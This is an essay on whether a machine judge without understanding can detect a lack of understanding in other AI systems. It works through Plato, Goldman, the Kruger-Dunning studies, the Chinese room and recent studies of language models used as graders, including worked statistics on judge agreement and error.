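# Can a machine judge that lacks understanding detect a lack of understanding in other systems?

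## The question and the terms it uses

A machine judge is any program that gives a verdict on another system's work. Machine judges have marked multiple-choice tests for decades. Today they also grade essays, explanations and conversations, and researchers use them to decide whether a system understands the world or a text. These abilities are hard to define, and the judge may lack them itself.

Someone might ask a language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) why ice floats. The model correctly answers that water molecules lock into an open lattice as they freeze, and that the lattice takes up more room than the liquid did, which makes ice less dense than water. A second language model, acting as judge, gives the answer full marks. But this explanation is so common in textbooks and web pages that a model needs little understanding to produce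 or recognise it. The person then asks the first model, the tested system, whether an ice cube floats in pure alcohol. Ice sinks in alcohol because it is denser, but suppose the tested system replies that ice floats in any liquid because of its lattice. Anyone who follows the physics can now tell that the system didn't understand its first answer. A judge with the same gap in understanding passes the second answer as well. A shared blind spot is an error that the judge and the tested system both make, so that the judge does not see it.

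Whether a judge that lacks understanding can detect the same lack in another system depends partly on the kind of judge. A marking script uses a fixed rule to compare an answer with a reference answer, which is a correct answer that people prepared in advance. It can mark a multiple-choice question about ice without knowing anything about ice. A statistical classifier learns from examples: people label a few thousand answers good or bad, and the program finds the features of the text that best predict the labels. Those features may have little to do with physics. If good answers in the sample tended to be long and to mention hydrogen bonds, the classifier will give marks for length and for mentioning hydrogen bonds. A surface pattern that produces correct verdicts without the ability behind them is called a shortcut, and the systems being tested can use shortcuts too. An LLM judge is a large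 language model prompted or trained to grade, often with a list of criteria and sometimes with a reference answer. How often its verdicts match those of experts has to be measured.

### Understanding as an ability

The other part of the answer depends on what "understanding" means. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the term has no agreed and rigorous definition. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, sorts the main accounts into two families. Ability-based accounts equate understanding something with performing well with it, while model-based accounts locate understanding inside the system and treat performance as only a clue to it.

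Understanding can be judged by test scores or by how a system works inside, and the two approaches can favor different systems. Imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One stores a table of past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. The other uses Newton's formula, ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. Someone who equates understanding with the test score will prefer the table, and someone who looks inside will prefer the formula. The disagreement shrinks once the test includes a time missing from the table, because only the formula can then give an answer. A sensible ability-based definition therefore treats understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a subject correctly across new and varied cases, rather than just as a good score.

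Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, turned this idea into something one can calculate with. Nobody understands things in general, so they begin with a scope: a set of questions on some subject, with a probability for each question of coming up. Every answer gets a score from 0 to 1, and a score of 0 marks it as "ridiculous". "I don't know" is a permitted answer. It scores badly if the question was 1 + 1, and well if the question was a famous open problem. A system understands the scope if it meets two conditions:

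- its average score over the scope reaches a passing grade, for example 0.7;
- the probability that it gives a ridiculous answer stays below a tiny limit, for example 0.001.

The second condition matters most. We can credit a physics student with understanding despite many wrong answers, but not if the student thinks that ice floats because cold things rise.

The limit on ridiculous answers also takes more questions to check than the average score does. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest setting the limit according to how long a test the system should get through without a ridiculous answer. For a 95% chance of getting through 100 questions, the rate of ridiculous answers can be no higher than about 0.0005, or one in 2,000. A system with a true rate of 0.003 would still have about a 5% chance (0.997^1000) of answering 1,000 random questions without a ridiculous answer. So 1,000 answers with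 none ridiculous rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 0.003, which is six times the limit. With 10,000 such answers, the bound falls to 0.0003 and the system passes. For the average, a mean score of 0.9 on 1,000 questions is enough to put the true value above 0.875 at the same confidence.

At $10 for each human assessment, judging 10,000 answers costs $100,000, and developers must pay again whenever they retrain the model. A machine judge could supply the scores that the definition depends on without this expense. But the limit of one ridiculous answer in 2,000 requires a very accurate judge. If the judge wrongly calls one good answer in 1,000 ridiculous, a flawless system will appear to exceed the limit. Missing absurdities at random does less harm, because asking more questions makes up for it, but more questions don't help if the judge misses the same kind of absurdity every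 time.

Explanations can cut the number of questions an examiner needs to ask. If a system states the procedure behind an answer, Leyton-Brown and Shoham give it credit for every other question that the procedure settles. Suppose half of a scope is multiplication and half is literature. Once the system has given a correct method for multiplying, the examiner can spend every remaining question on literature, which in their example halves the margin of error on both conditions. For ice, the rule "a solid floats if it is less dense than the liquid" covers alcohol, mercury and everything else in the laboratory. Leyton-Brown and Shoham state that this approach assumes the system really used the procedure it gave and would use it every time. These assumptions fail in the ice example, because the tested system wrote down the right principle but did not apply it.

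### The Turing test

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question of whether machines can think was too vague to discuss, and proposed a game that tests machines by their answers instead. In what became the standard version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. The machine does well if interrogators often get it wrong. Turing expected that within about fifty years the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. He likened the game to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". *The Turing Test*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that passing gives good grounds for crediting a machine with intelligence, but failing does not show that the machine lacks intelligence,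 because an intelligent machine might be bad at passing for human or refuse to lie.

The judge in Turing's test is a person, though a later variant, the inverted Turing test, gives a machine that job. People are not especially good at it, and even a judge with full understanding can err in both directions. In his 1981 article *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block describes ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and turning them into questions. The secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block also warns that a human judge may mark down an intelligent machine for its machine-like style.

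### Understanding as a grasp of meaning

Many philosophers think that good answers, however many, are not enough for understanding. They think a system must also grasp what its words mean, which is a fact about what goes on inside it.

The best-known argument that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding is the Chinese room. Searle (1980) imagines himself alone in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he produces excellent answers by following the rules and matching characters by shape. To the people outside, the room seems to hold a Chinese speaker. Yet Searle understands neither the questions nor the answers. A computer running the same program does only what he does, so he concludes that it would not understand them either.

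The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, leave the room and be the whole system, and he still would not know the Chinese for "hamburger". *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that some critics, including Block, compare a Searle who had memorised everything to a case of multiple personality, with a Chinese speaker in his head whom he knows nothing about. Others point out that we also rely only on behaviour when we credit other people with understanding.

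Block's own machine is simpler, and it is more useful to anyone designing tests. Two parties could type an enormous but finite number of different conversations in an hour. A very large team picks out all those in which one party's contributions make sense and records them on tape. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and types out the next line. It searches again each time the interrogator replies, so it answers sensibly whatever anyone types. Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster" because a programmer has already thought of every clever remark it makes.

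The obvious objection to Block's machine, which he raises himself, is that nobody could build it. He assumes that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. That gives 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. Critics respond that Turing was asking about machines people might actually build. They apply the same arithmetic to Searle's room, whose rules would need an entry for every distorted or oddly drawn character a questioner could send in.

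The arithmetic rules out building Block's tape in practice. It is a weaker objection to Searle's argument, because his rules are a program, and a program can compute a reply that nobody stored. It does mean that no real machine can get through long, varied and unpredictable questioning using stored replies alone. This limit does not apply to short tests. Block suspected that a modest store of conversations, combined with ELIZA's tricks, might do as well in conversation as most people would.

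How understanding is defined affects what any behavioural test can show, whoever the judge is. If understanding is an ability, a test can measure it directly, and the remaining issues are practical: whether the questions were new, varied and numerous enough, and whether the marking was right. Testers call the general issue validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. If understanding is an inner grasp of meaning, behaviour is only evidence of it. A physics professor who questions the tested system about ice is then in the same position as an LLM judge, because both see only the answers, and the answers would be the same if the system had no inner grasp of meaning. This limits behavioural tests, but it gives no reason to prefer a human judge.

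### Do present models understand?

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, calls the field "deeply divided" on whether language models understand what they read and write. The linguist Emily Bender thinks they don't. In interviews summarised in Antipov's *А ИИ вообще разумен?* (2026), she argues that models learn patterns among words, that using words skilfully doesn't prove they grasp meaning, and that readers supply the meaning themselves without noticing. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has a more practical doubt. ChatGPT can explain how to fix a dishwasher by pressing the red button to the left of the door, but it may not be able to apply its own advice if there are two red buttons.

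Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz take the other side. Downes (2026) summarises their account in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. On this account, models form internal features that work like concepts, keep track of how things stand in the world, and can grasp principles that unify many separate facts. The models do this by running many mechanisms in parallel, where a person would look for a single rule. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, argues that understanding mostly doesn't depend on consciousness, and does not claim that models feel anything. Bender and her co-authors coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021 for systems that string words together by probability. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the argument behind the phrase relies on a theory that words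 get their meaning by referring to things outside language. On theories that place a word's meaning in its relations to other words, text alone might be enough.

Much of this disagreement is about which sense of "understanding" to use. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) largely accepts both sides' points, saying that current models show substantial functional understanding in bounded domains but lack the experiential understanding that people have. Mitchell's dishwasher example can be tested, whereas no test result would refute Bender's objection.

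### Misses, false alarms and base rates

A judge can make two kinds of error. It can pass a system or answer that lacks understanding, which is a miss, or fail one that shows understanding, which is a false alarm. A reliable judge rarely makes either error, but how much to trust a particular verdict also depends on the base rate, the share of tested systems that lack understanding.

Suppose that 20 of 100 systems lack understanding, and that the judge misses 30% of those and wrongly fails 10% of the rest. It catches 14 of the 20 and lets 6 through. Of the 80 sound systems it fails 8. So it flags 22 systems, of which 14 deserve it, and it passes 78, of which 6 lack understanding. A flag from this judge is right about two times in three, and a pass more than nine times in ten. Keep the judge exactly as it is and change only the systems, and those figures move a long way:

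| Systems lacking understanding, out of 100 | Flagged | Flags that are deserved | Passed | Passes that are undeserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 7 (44%) | 84 | 3 (4%) |
| 20 | 22 | 14 (64%) | 78 | 6 (8%) |
| 60 | 46 | 42 (91%) | 54 | 18 (33%) |

Most of the judge's flags are false when failures are rare, and a third of its passes are wrong when failures are common. A single accuracy figure doesn't show either problem. In the top row, the judge gives the right verdict on 88 systems out of 100, but a judge that passed every system would get 90 right without detecting any failures.

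To work out the 30% and the 10%, someone must run the judge on systems or answers with true labels, which are verdicts known to be correct, usually because experts gave them. If understanding is an ability, long and careful testing can supply such labels. If it is an inner grasp of meaning, nobody has a true label for any machine, so nobody can say how often any judge, program or person, misses.

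## The argument that only understanding can recognise its absence

A judge with the same gap in physics as the tested system will accept the system's wrong answer about ice and alcohol. Plato's *Charmides* (fourth century BC, translated by W.R.M. Lamb in 1927) contains an argument for a much stronger claim, that nobody can recognise a lack of understanding in a subject without understanding the subject.

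In the dialogue, Critias has defined temperance as a "science of science", a general knowledge of what is knowledge and what isn't. Socrates grants for the moment that such a thing exists and asks what its owner could do with it. People know health through medicine and building through the builder's art. General knowledge of knowledge would therefore tell its owner only that someone knows something, and not what. Suppose this person meets a man who claims to be a doctor. Socrates' reasoning then runs as follows:

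1. The only way to test whether the man knows medicine is to examine what he says and does about health and disease.
2. To examine this is to find out whether his words are true and his treatment is right.
3. Nobody can find out either without knowing medicine.
4. So only a doctor can tell a doctor from a quack.

Socrates extends the conclusion to every craft. For an LLM judge, this would mean that a model ignorant of physics cannot tell whether another model understands physics. Socrates does concede that people with a general knowledge of knowledge will "probe more surely" what others know about subjects they have learnt themselves. On this view, skill at judging adds to knowledge of the subject but can't replace it, so teaching a model to grade more strictly won't teach it physics.

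The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Two premises look doubtful, because there may be evidence about a doctor besides his medical words and deeds, and an outsider may be able to check some of those deeds.

### What a novice has to go on

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes up Plato's question for a layperson who hears two supposed experts contradict each other. This novice trusts no opinion of his own on the subject and has no time to become an expert. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the novice can either try to settle the issue himself or judge how reliable the two speakers are. Goldman chooses the second, because the experts' training gives them too large an advantage over the novice on the issue itself. He lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might use.

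The novice can listen to the experts argue. He can't check most of their premises, which Goldman calls esoteric because only someone with the expertise can tell whether they are true. But he may notice that one expert offers a rebuttal to every point while the other offers none, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman thinks this inference is reasonable but delicate, since a quick and smooth manner can come from coaching. An LLM judge can track which points went unanswered, but it still has to tell a rebuttal from a paragraph that only looks like one. Fluency is an even poorer guide with language models, which write smoothly about things they get wrong. The method also relies on an opponent who understands the subject well enough to find the real mistakes.

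A simple program could count how many other experts agree, but the count's value as evidence depends on how they came to agree. Suppose an expert accepts 80% of the true claims in her field and 20% of the false ones. A novice who gave a claim a 50% chance of being true should raise his estimate to 80% when he hears that she accepts it. If a second expert with the same record accepts it independently, the estimate should rise to about 94% (odds of 16 to 1). But if the second expert is a disciple who repeats whatever she says, he would have agreed whether the claim was true or false, so the estimate should stay at 80%.

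Goldman shows that the same holds for a disciple who follows her only some of the time, as long as he is as likely to follow her into an error as into a truth. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's general principle is false and that Goldman's proof makes an illegitimate assumption. Language models learn from much of the same text, so ten of them may be closer to ten disciples than to ten experts. Pooling opinions works only if at least some of the voters have understanding and their errors differ from one voter to the next.

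Appraisals by third parties include degrees, professional licences and ratings. The machine equivalent is a published test score, which any program can look up. The program then relies entirely on the understanding of whoever gave the test. Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement, because established authorities certify people who have mastered the methods and facts that those authorities consider fundamental. If the authorities are wrong, the people they certify have learned the same mistakes.

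Signs of bias are often the easiest evidence for an outsider to get. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader can check who sponsored a study without knowing any oncology. A machine judge could likewise take into account that a developer chose which of its system's answers to publish, or trained the system to win approval from raters. This would give the judge a reason to discount some evidence, but the absence of such bias wouldn't show that a system understands anything.

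Goldman thinks that a track record may be the novice's best evidence, and it is also the best answer to Plato. To use it, the novice has to know which of the expert's past answers were right, which seems to require the knowledge he lacks. Goldman replies that a statement can be esoteric at one time and checkable by anyone later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will see whether it happens. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about air conditioners can tell that one works again after a repair. A long run of successes is hard to attribute to luck, especially when a doctor has to choose among tens of thousands of medicines.

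This undermines the premise that nobody can check a treatment without knowing medicine. A program can compare astronomical forecasts with outcomes without understanding astronomy. Medical treatments are harder to check because many patients recover on their own, including those treated by quacks. Goldman notes in passing that the repaired system should recover faster than untreated ones. Someone therefore has to arrange a fair comparison, which requires some understanding of experiments but no ability to treat patients.

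Goldman points out that a novice on a jury can't leave the court to look up an expert witness's past successes. A machine judge is better placed in this respect, because an examiner can put thousands of questions to a language model and choose ones whose outcomes are already known.

### People who perform badly as judges

Psychologists can measure whether people without knowledge make poor judges. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that in subjects such as grammar, the skills needed to do well are often the same skills needed to recognise who has done well. In four studies, students at Cornell University took a test and then estimated how they had done. In one study, 65 students rated jokes, and their ratings were compared with those of professional comedians. The others tested logic (45 students in one study and 140 in another) and grammar (84 students).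 On average, those in the bottom quarter did better than about 12% of the students but estimated that they had done better than about 62%.

A follow-up to Kruger and Dunning's grammar test matters more for machine judges than their famous result about self-knowledge, because it tested how well people judge others. A few weeks after the test, they invited back 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top. They gave each student five classmates' papers and asked how many of the 20 questions each classmate had answered correctly. The top students' marks had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom students, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. The bottom students' marks were off by a total of 17.4 questions over the five papers, or about 3.5 a paper, compared with a total of 9.2 for the top students.

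A simple model shows how ignorance could produce such errors. Suppose a student marks a paper by comparing each answer with the one he would have given. The bottom students had got 9.2 of the 20 questions right, or 46%, so they would wrongly fail 54% of correct answers. How many wrong answers they passed would depend on whether people make the same mistakes. If students who erred chose at random among the four wrong options, a bottom student would pass only about 14% of wrong answers. If they all chose the same wrong option, he would pass 54%. So the grader's lack of knowledge causes the false alarms, while many of the misses come from mistakes the grader shares with the student being marked.

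In the last of their four studies, Kruger and Dunning tested whether training would help poor performers judge their own work. Students solved ten logic puzzles, and the bottom quarter got an average of 0.3 right but believed they had got 5.5. Half of the students then took a lesson of about ten minutes in solving such puzzles, and everyone went back over their own answers to say which were right. Bottom students who had taken the lesson classified an average of 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, compared with 3.5 for those who hadn't. Teaching people the subject made them better judges, as we would expect from Plato's argument. But the puzzles were all of one type and nearly all of these students' answers were wrong, so learning a single rule might have been enough to improve their judgements that much.

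Critics have mostly attacked the claim about self-knowledge. One problem is regression to the mean. A test score reflects luck as well as skill, and the students with the lowest scores will include many who were unlucky that day. Their estimates of themselves don't include the bad luck, so they look too high. Another problem is that people in general rate themselves better than average. If every student guessed the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter would overestimate themselves by about 52 points and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by about 22. That is close to the published pattern, even though no student in this example has more insight than another. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) attributes the pattern to the limits of the scale, because someone near the bottom has hardly any room to guess too low.

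McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They gave 151 students and graduates 48 visual reasoning puzzles to measure skill, then another 90 to measure self-knowledge, so that the same luck couldn't affect both measures. After each puzzle in the second set, people rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Less skilled people still overestimated their results more, but their low scores were enough to account for this, and differences in insight explained none of it. Weak performers were also less confident than strong ones, contrary to the popular image of incompetent people as very sure of themselves.

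The one finding that held up was that people who were worse at the puzzles were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.66 between the two abilities. McIntosh and colleagues think this is unsurprising, since a person who lacks the information to solve a puzzle also lacks the information to know whether their solution is right. They found no sign that weak performers made poorer use of the information they did have.

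Dunning had defended the original explanation earlier that year in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (2022). He cited a study that sorted economics students by their previous grades instead of by their scores on the exam they were estimating. The effect shrank but remained. In another study, 36 of 95 medical students failed a resuscitation test, and only three of the 36 realised it before seeing a video of themselves. He also cited *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021), which reported two studies with more than 3,500 people each. The model that best fitted the data assumed that poor performers are worse at judging whether their answers are correct.

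The two camps therefore disagree about why weak performers overestimate themselves, but both accept that weak performers are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is the judge's whole job. The statistical objections also have little force against the grammar-marking result, because the students there were estimating other people's scores. However, that result rests on 36 people, and the difference only just reached the usual standard of statistical significance.

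These experiments support a weaker claim than Plato's. The bottom students marked poorly, but a correlation of 0.37 means their marks still carried some information. Judging ability seems to rise with knowledge of the subject, with no sharp line between the doctor and everyone else. Weak judges may also err more in one direction than the other. In a talk on the "predicament of the flawed evaluator", Dunning argues that people often fail to recognise high competence in others. A weak machine judge might similarly report a lack of understanding in systems that are better than it is.

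### Does a detector need what it detects?

A thermometer detects fever without feeling temperature, and a stopwatch can pick out the fastest runner although it can't run. So the general principle that one must have a thing to detect it is false. Kruger and Dunning also mention basketball coaches who can't dunk, and art appraisers who can recognise fine calligraphy but lack the steady hand to produce it.

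These cases don't refute Plato. The coach can't play well, but he does understand basketball. The thermometer can detect fever by measuring a single quantity. No instrument measures a person's understanding of physics, which can show in any number of answers, including answers to questions nobody has asked yet. A defender of Plato can therefore say that understanding is a special case, since the judge has to work out whether each new answer is right.

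If understanding is an ability, this defence succeeds against a judge that is always right and needs no reference answers. If a program could correctly mark every possible answer about floating and sinking in this way, anyone could also use it to answer the questions, by submitting "ice floats in pure alcohol" and "ice sinks in pure alcohol" and keeping the statement that passed. Such a judge therefore already has the knowledge and can apply it to new cases, which is what understanding means on the ability-based definition. For questions with long answers, finding one that passes might take too long to be practical, so a system that can judge answers can't always produce them.

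None of this shows that the judge must grasp the meaning of what it marks. The man in Searle's Chinese room could mark Chinese exam papers by following a good enough rule book. He would apply a great deal of knowledge correctly but, on Searle's view, would not understand a word of the papers.

Real judges are neither perfect nor unaided, and they don't have to be perfect to find a lack of understanding. On Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition, a system fails if it gives ridiculous answers even slightly too often, however good the rest are. A judge that recognises only some of those answers can still expose the system. For example, a judge whose only information is that ice sinks in pure alcohol can detect the error when a system answers that ice floats in every liquid. It can't certify a system that gets this question right, because the system may answer questions about mercury badly. Plato's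 argument is therefore much stronger against a judge that claims to confirm understanding than against one that claims only to find a lack of it.

A limited judge works only while the sign it looks for remains a reliable indicator of the ability. A patient can lower the reading on an oral thermometer by drinking iced water first, and a quack can pass a licensing exam by memorising the answers. Language models can learn the answers to published tests from their training text without anyone intending to cheat. When that happens, a fixed set of questions may stop detecting systems that lack understanding, and someone who understands the subject has to write new ones.

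### The judge's understanding and the designer's

The thermometer needs no understanding of its own because other people supplied the understanding. Its makers knew how liquids expand as they warm, and physicians worked out which temperatures indicate illness. A parent who knows neither can still read the result. In the same way, a physicist puts her understanding into a marking script, which can then mark a million papers. Plato's argument leaves this arrangement out because he considers only a judge who must check the doctor's words by himself.

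A designer's understanding helps only with answers she foresaw. Suppose her script marks the alcohol question by accepting answers that contain "sinks" unless they also contain "floats". One student writes that ice sinks because alcohol is wetter than water, and passes. Another gives a better answer, that ice sinks in pure alcohol but floats in whisky, which is more than half water and therefore denser, and fails. The physicist would have caught both marking errors if she had read the answers herself. The more freedom a test gives in how to answer, the less understanding the designer can supply in advance, and the more the judge needs of its own.

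The designer also decides what the test measures. A judge can check whether a predicted eclipse happens without knowing any astronomy. But the system might have copied the date from an almanac, in which case its success wouldn't show whether it understands orbits. The designer has to notice this and ask instead about an imaginary planet with two moons. Otherwise the test would be invalid, even if the judge marked every answer correctly.

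Asking only whether the judge understands is therefore misleading, because a simple script with a good designer may be a better judge than a language model with a careless one. Understanding can also be missing from both the design and the marking. For example, a developer might have one language model write the questions and reference answers and another mark the replies. If nobody who knows the subject checks any of this, the procedure is only as good as the models' grasp of the subject, and models that learned from the same text as the tested system may share its mistakes.

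### Who certifies the certifier?

If the understanding lies with the judge's designer rather than the judge, the same question arises about the designer. When a physicist's labels show that an LLM judge is accurate, a reader may ask how anyone knows the physicist is right. Her university vouches for her, but it relies on the judgement of other physicists, and earlier physicists trained them. Such a chain might go on forever or loop back on itself, as when two language models each rate the other highly. Neither kind of chain gives an outsider a reason to trust anyone in it.

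According to the philosopher Philip Kitcher, whose account Goldman summarises, a scientist judges some colleagues by comparing their views with her own, and then relies on those colleagues' opinions of others. This method starts from what she already believes about the subject. A novice has no such starting point, and neither does a judge that lacks understanding.

Goldman ends the chain of credentials at outcomes that outsiders can see. Some people have repeatedly predicted eclipses or repaired machines, and anyone could watch them succeed. If they train others, the trainees plausibly have similar knowledge, and if they vouch for experts they didn't train, that is evidence too. Credentials that trace back to such successes have real weight. Not every profession has this support. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals have plenty of credentials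 but that their real expertise is very much in doubt.

Outcomes are a better guide to the certified people's ability than their own opinion of it. Research covered in UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments* found that tournament chess players remain overconfident even though they have years of precise public results to learn from. The same caution applies to a judge that reports high confidence in its verdicts.

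A chain also loses accuracy at each link. Suppose an expert's verdicts are right 95% of the time, the people she trains agree with her on 95% of cases, and an LLM judge agrees with them on 95%. In the worst case, the errors never overlap and the judge is right only 85% of the time. Developers can shorten the chain by checking a judge directly against cases with known answers, ideally from experiments.

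How far back the chain has to go depends on the subject. Anyone who doubts the physicist about ice can drop an ice cube into pure alcohol. Interpretations of texts are harder to test. A cook can test an interpretation of a recipe by following it, but no experiment shows whether a line of poetry is ironic. In such cases the chain usually stops at agreement among careful readers, who may have learnt the same misreading from the same teachers.

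## Judging an answer by reading it unaided

Plato's argument should apply most strongly when a judge has only the answer to work from. Developers often use LLM judges this way, because nobody has written a reference answer or because the question has many acceptable answers.

The developer writes a prompt that contains the question, the tested system's answer and some criteria. A typical prompt, printed in *TrustJudge* (2025), tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore length. The judge then writes a short explanation and a verdict, which is in a fixed format, such as a letter in square brackets, so that a script can extract it. A language model generates its text in order, so its explanation can affect the verdict only if it comes first. Some judges grade one answer at a time and others choose the better of two.

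The criteria may include a scale. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) uses one that runs from 1, for a clear falsehood or misconception, to 5, for a fully truthful answer that doesn't mislead. On this scale, the claim that ice floats in any liquid deserves a 1 or a 2. But such a prompt doesn't include the fact that ice sinks in alcohol, so the judge has to know already that the claim is false.

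### Can the judge answer the question itself?

Nobody can measure a judge's understanding directly, so researchers use its ability to answer the same questions as a proxy. They compare its grading on the questions it gets right with its grading on the rest. If Plato is right, its grading should be much worse on the questions it gets wrong.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on 200 questions. Financial professionals wrote 160 of them, with answers, and spent about an hour on each. The other 40 were maths and reasoning questions from an existing test. Six language models answered all 200 questions. Three people graded each of the 1,200 responses and failed it if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict, and five of the six models then graded the rest.

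In one question, Abigail leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 after one year and $9,000 after two, and wants to know what expense to show for 2023. The correct answer is $7,875, because the total of $21,000 is spread evenly over the lease, at $10,500 a year, and only nine months of the lease fall in 2023. A judge that doesn't know this rule may find nothing wrong with a tidy explanation that ends in $3,000, a tempting answer because it is what she paid that year.

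Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. If both graders pass half of the answers, chance alone gives 50% agreement, and kappa is the share of the other 50 points that they achieve. A kappa of 0.46 then means that they agree on 73% of answers, and a kappa of 0.16 means 58%. These are the results for grading one answer at a time, where "solved" questions are those that the judge had itself answered correctly:

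| Judge | Solved, no reference | Missed, no reference | Solved, with expert's answer | Missed, with expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, four of the five judges graded clearly worse on the questions they had answered incorrectly themselves. The fifth judge, Yi, graded poorly on everything, which is the main reason its scores on the questions it got right and the ones it got wrong are too close to tell apart.

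When GPT-4o received the expert's answer to questions it had missed, its agreement with the human verdicts on the same responses rose from 0.16 to 0.81 (last column). The judge had therefore lacked the information in the reference answer. Missed questions tend to be harder, but unreliable human grading is unlikely to explain the low agreement, because the verdicts were consistent enough for the judge to match once it had that answer.

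A weak judge with good reference answers could even outperform a strong judge without them. Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could agree with the experts more closely when it had their answers than the much larger GPT-4o did without them. Who had written the reference mattered little, as long as it was correct. On questions that GPT-4o had solved, the five judges' overall agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.69 when they had the experts' answers, 0.61 when they had answers that GPT-4o had written and people had checked, and 0.46 when they had no reference. It fell to 0.21 when the references contained a deliberate mistake.

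It is risky to replace a reference answer with the judge's own unchecked answer. In another part of the study, the judges had to pick the correct one of two responses, which was easier than grading one alone. GPT-4o scored 0.78 on questions it had solved and 0.30 on those it had missed. On the missed questions, its score fell to 0.16 when it used its own answer as the reference.

### Solving and judging, question by question

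These results suggest that a developer should use whichever model answers best as the judge. JudgeBench, a benchmark that Tan and colleagues published in 2025, supports this. It consists of pairs of responses that differ in correctness, according to *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026). Krumdick and colleagues report that judges did poorly on it, and Tan and colleagues found that how well models judged correlated strongly with how well they solved problems.

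A stronger model tends to be better at everything, so a correlation across models doesn't settle the matter. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, therefore looked at individual questions. Three weaker models answered 100 questions from each of 21 tasks, which included exam questions, school maths and writing. Eleven models, most of them stronger, then answered the same questions and graded the weaker models' answers.

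The judges scored far higher on questions they could answer themselves, but the gap may overstate how much knowing the answer helped. On a set of hard exam questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 91 out of 100 when judging answers to questions it had solved and 35 for questions it had missed. The score depends on picking out correct answers, and the weaker models presumably gave few of those to the questions the judge had missed. With so few to find, even a careful judge would score badly.

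Lin and colleagues removed this effect with a partial correlation. For every question they recorded whether the judge solved it (G), whether its verdict was right (J) and whether the answer it graded was correct (A), each as a 0 or a 1. They then calculated:

r(G,J given A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²) × (1 − r(J,A)²)]

Suppose that solving and judging correlate at 0.5, and that they correlate with A at 0.4 and 0.6. Subtracting 0.4 × 0.6 from 0.5 leaves 0.26, and dividing by 0.73 gives a partial correlation of about 0.35. The rest of the original 0.5 came from A.

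Across 33 combinations of judge and dataset, 25 of these partial correlations were below 0.3 and none reached 0.5. Lin and colleagues infer that a model's judging ability is largely independent of its ability to answer. That seems too strong, because a small correlation between yes-or-no variables can accompany a large difference in accuracy. If a judge solves 70% of the questions and gives the right verdict on 80% of the answers, a correlation of 0.25 (ignoring the adjustment for A) would mean that its verdicts are right about 87% of the time on questions it solved and 65% on questions it missed. Its error rate would be more than twice as high on the questions it missed, which is roughly what Plato would expect.

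But the link is weaker than his argument suggests, and it can fail in both directions. A judge that can't solve a question may still reject a wrong answer because it differs from the judge's own wrong answer, as a weak student might when marking a classmate's grammar test.

A judge can also solve a question and then fail to use what it knows when grading. On the hard exam questions, Llama 3.1 405B scored only around 60% at grading wrong answers to questions it had solved. Similarly, the tested system in the ice example stated the right principle but didn't apply it.

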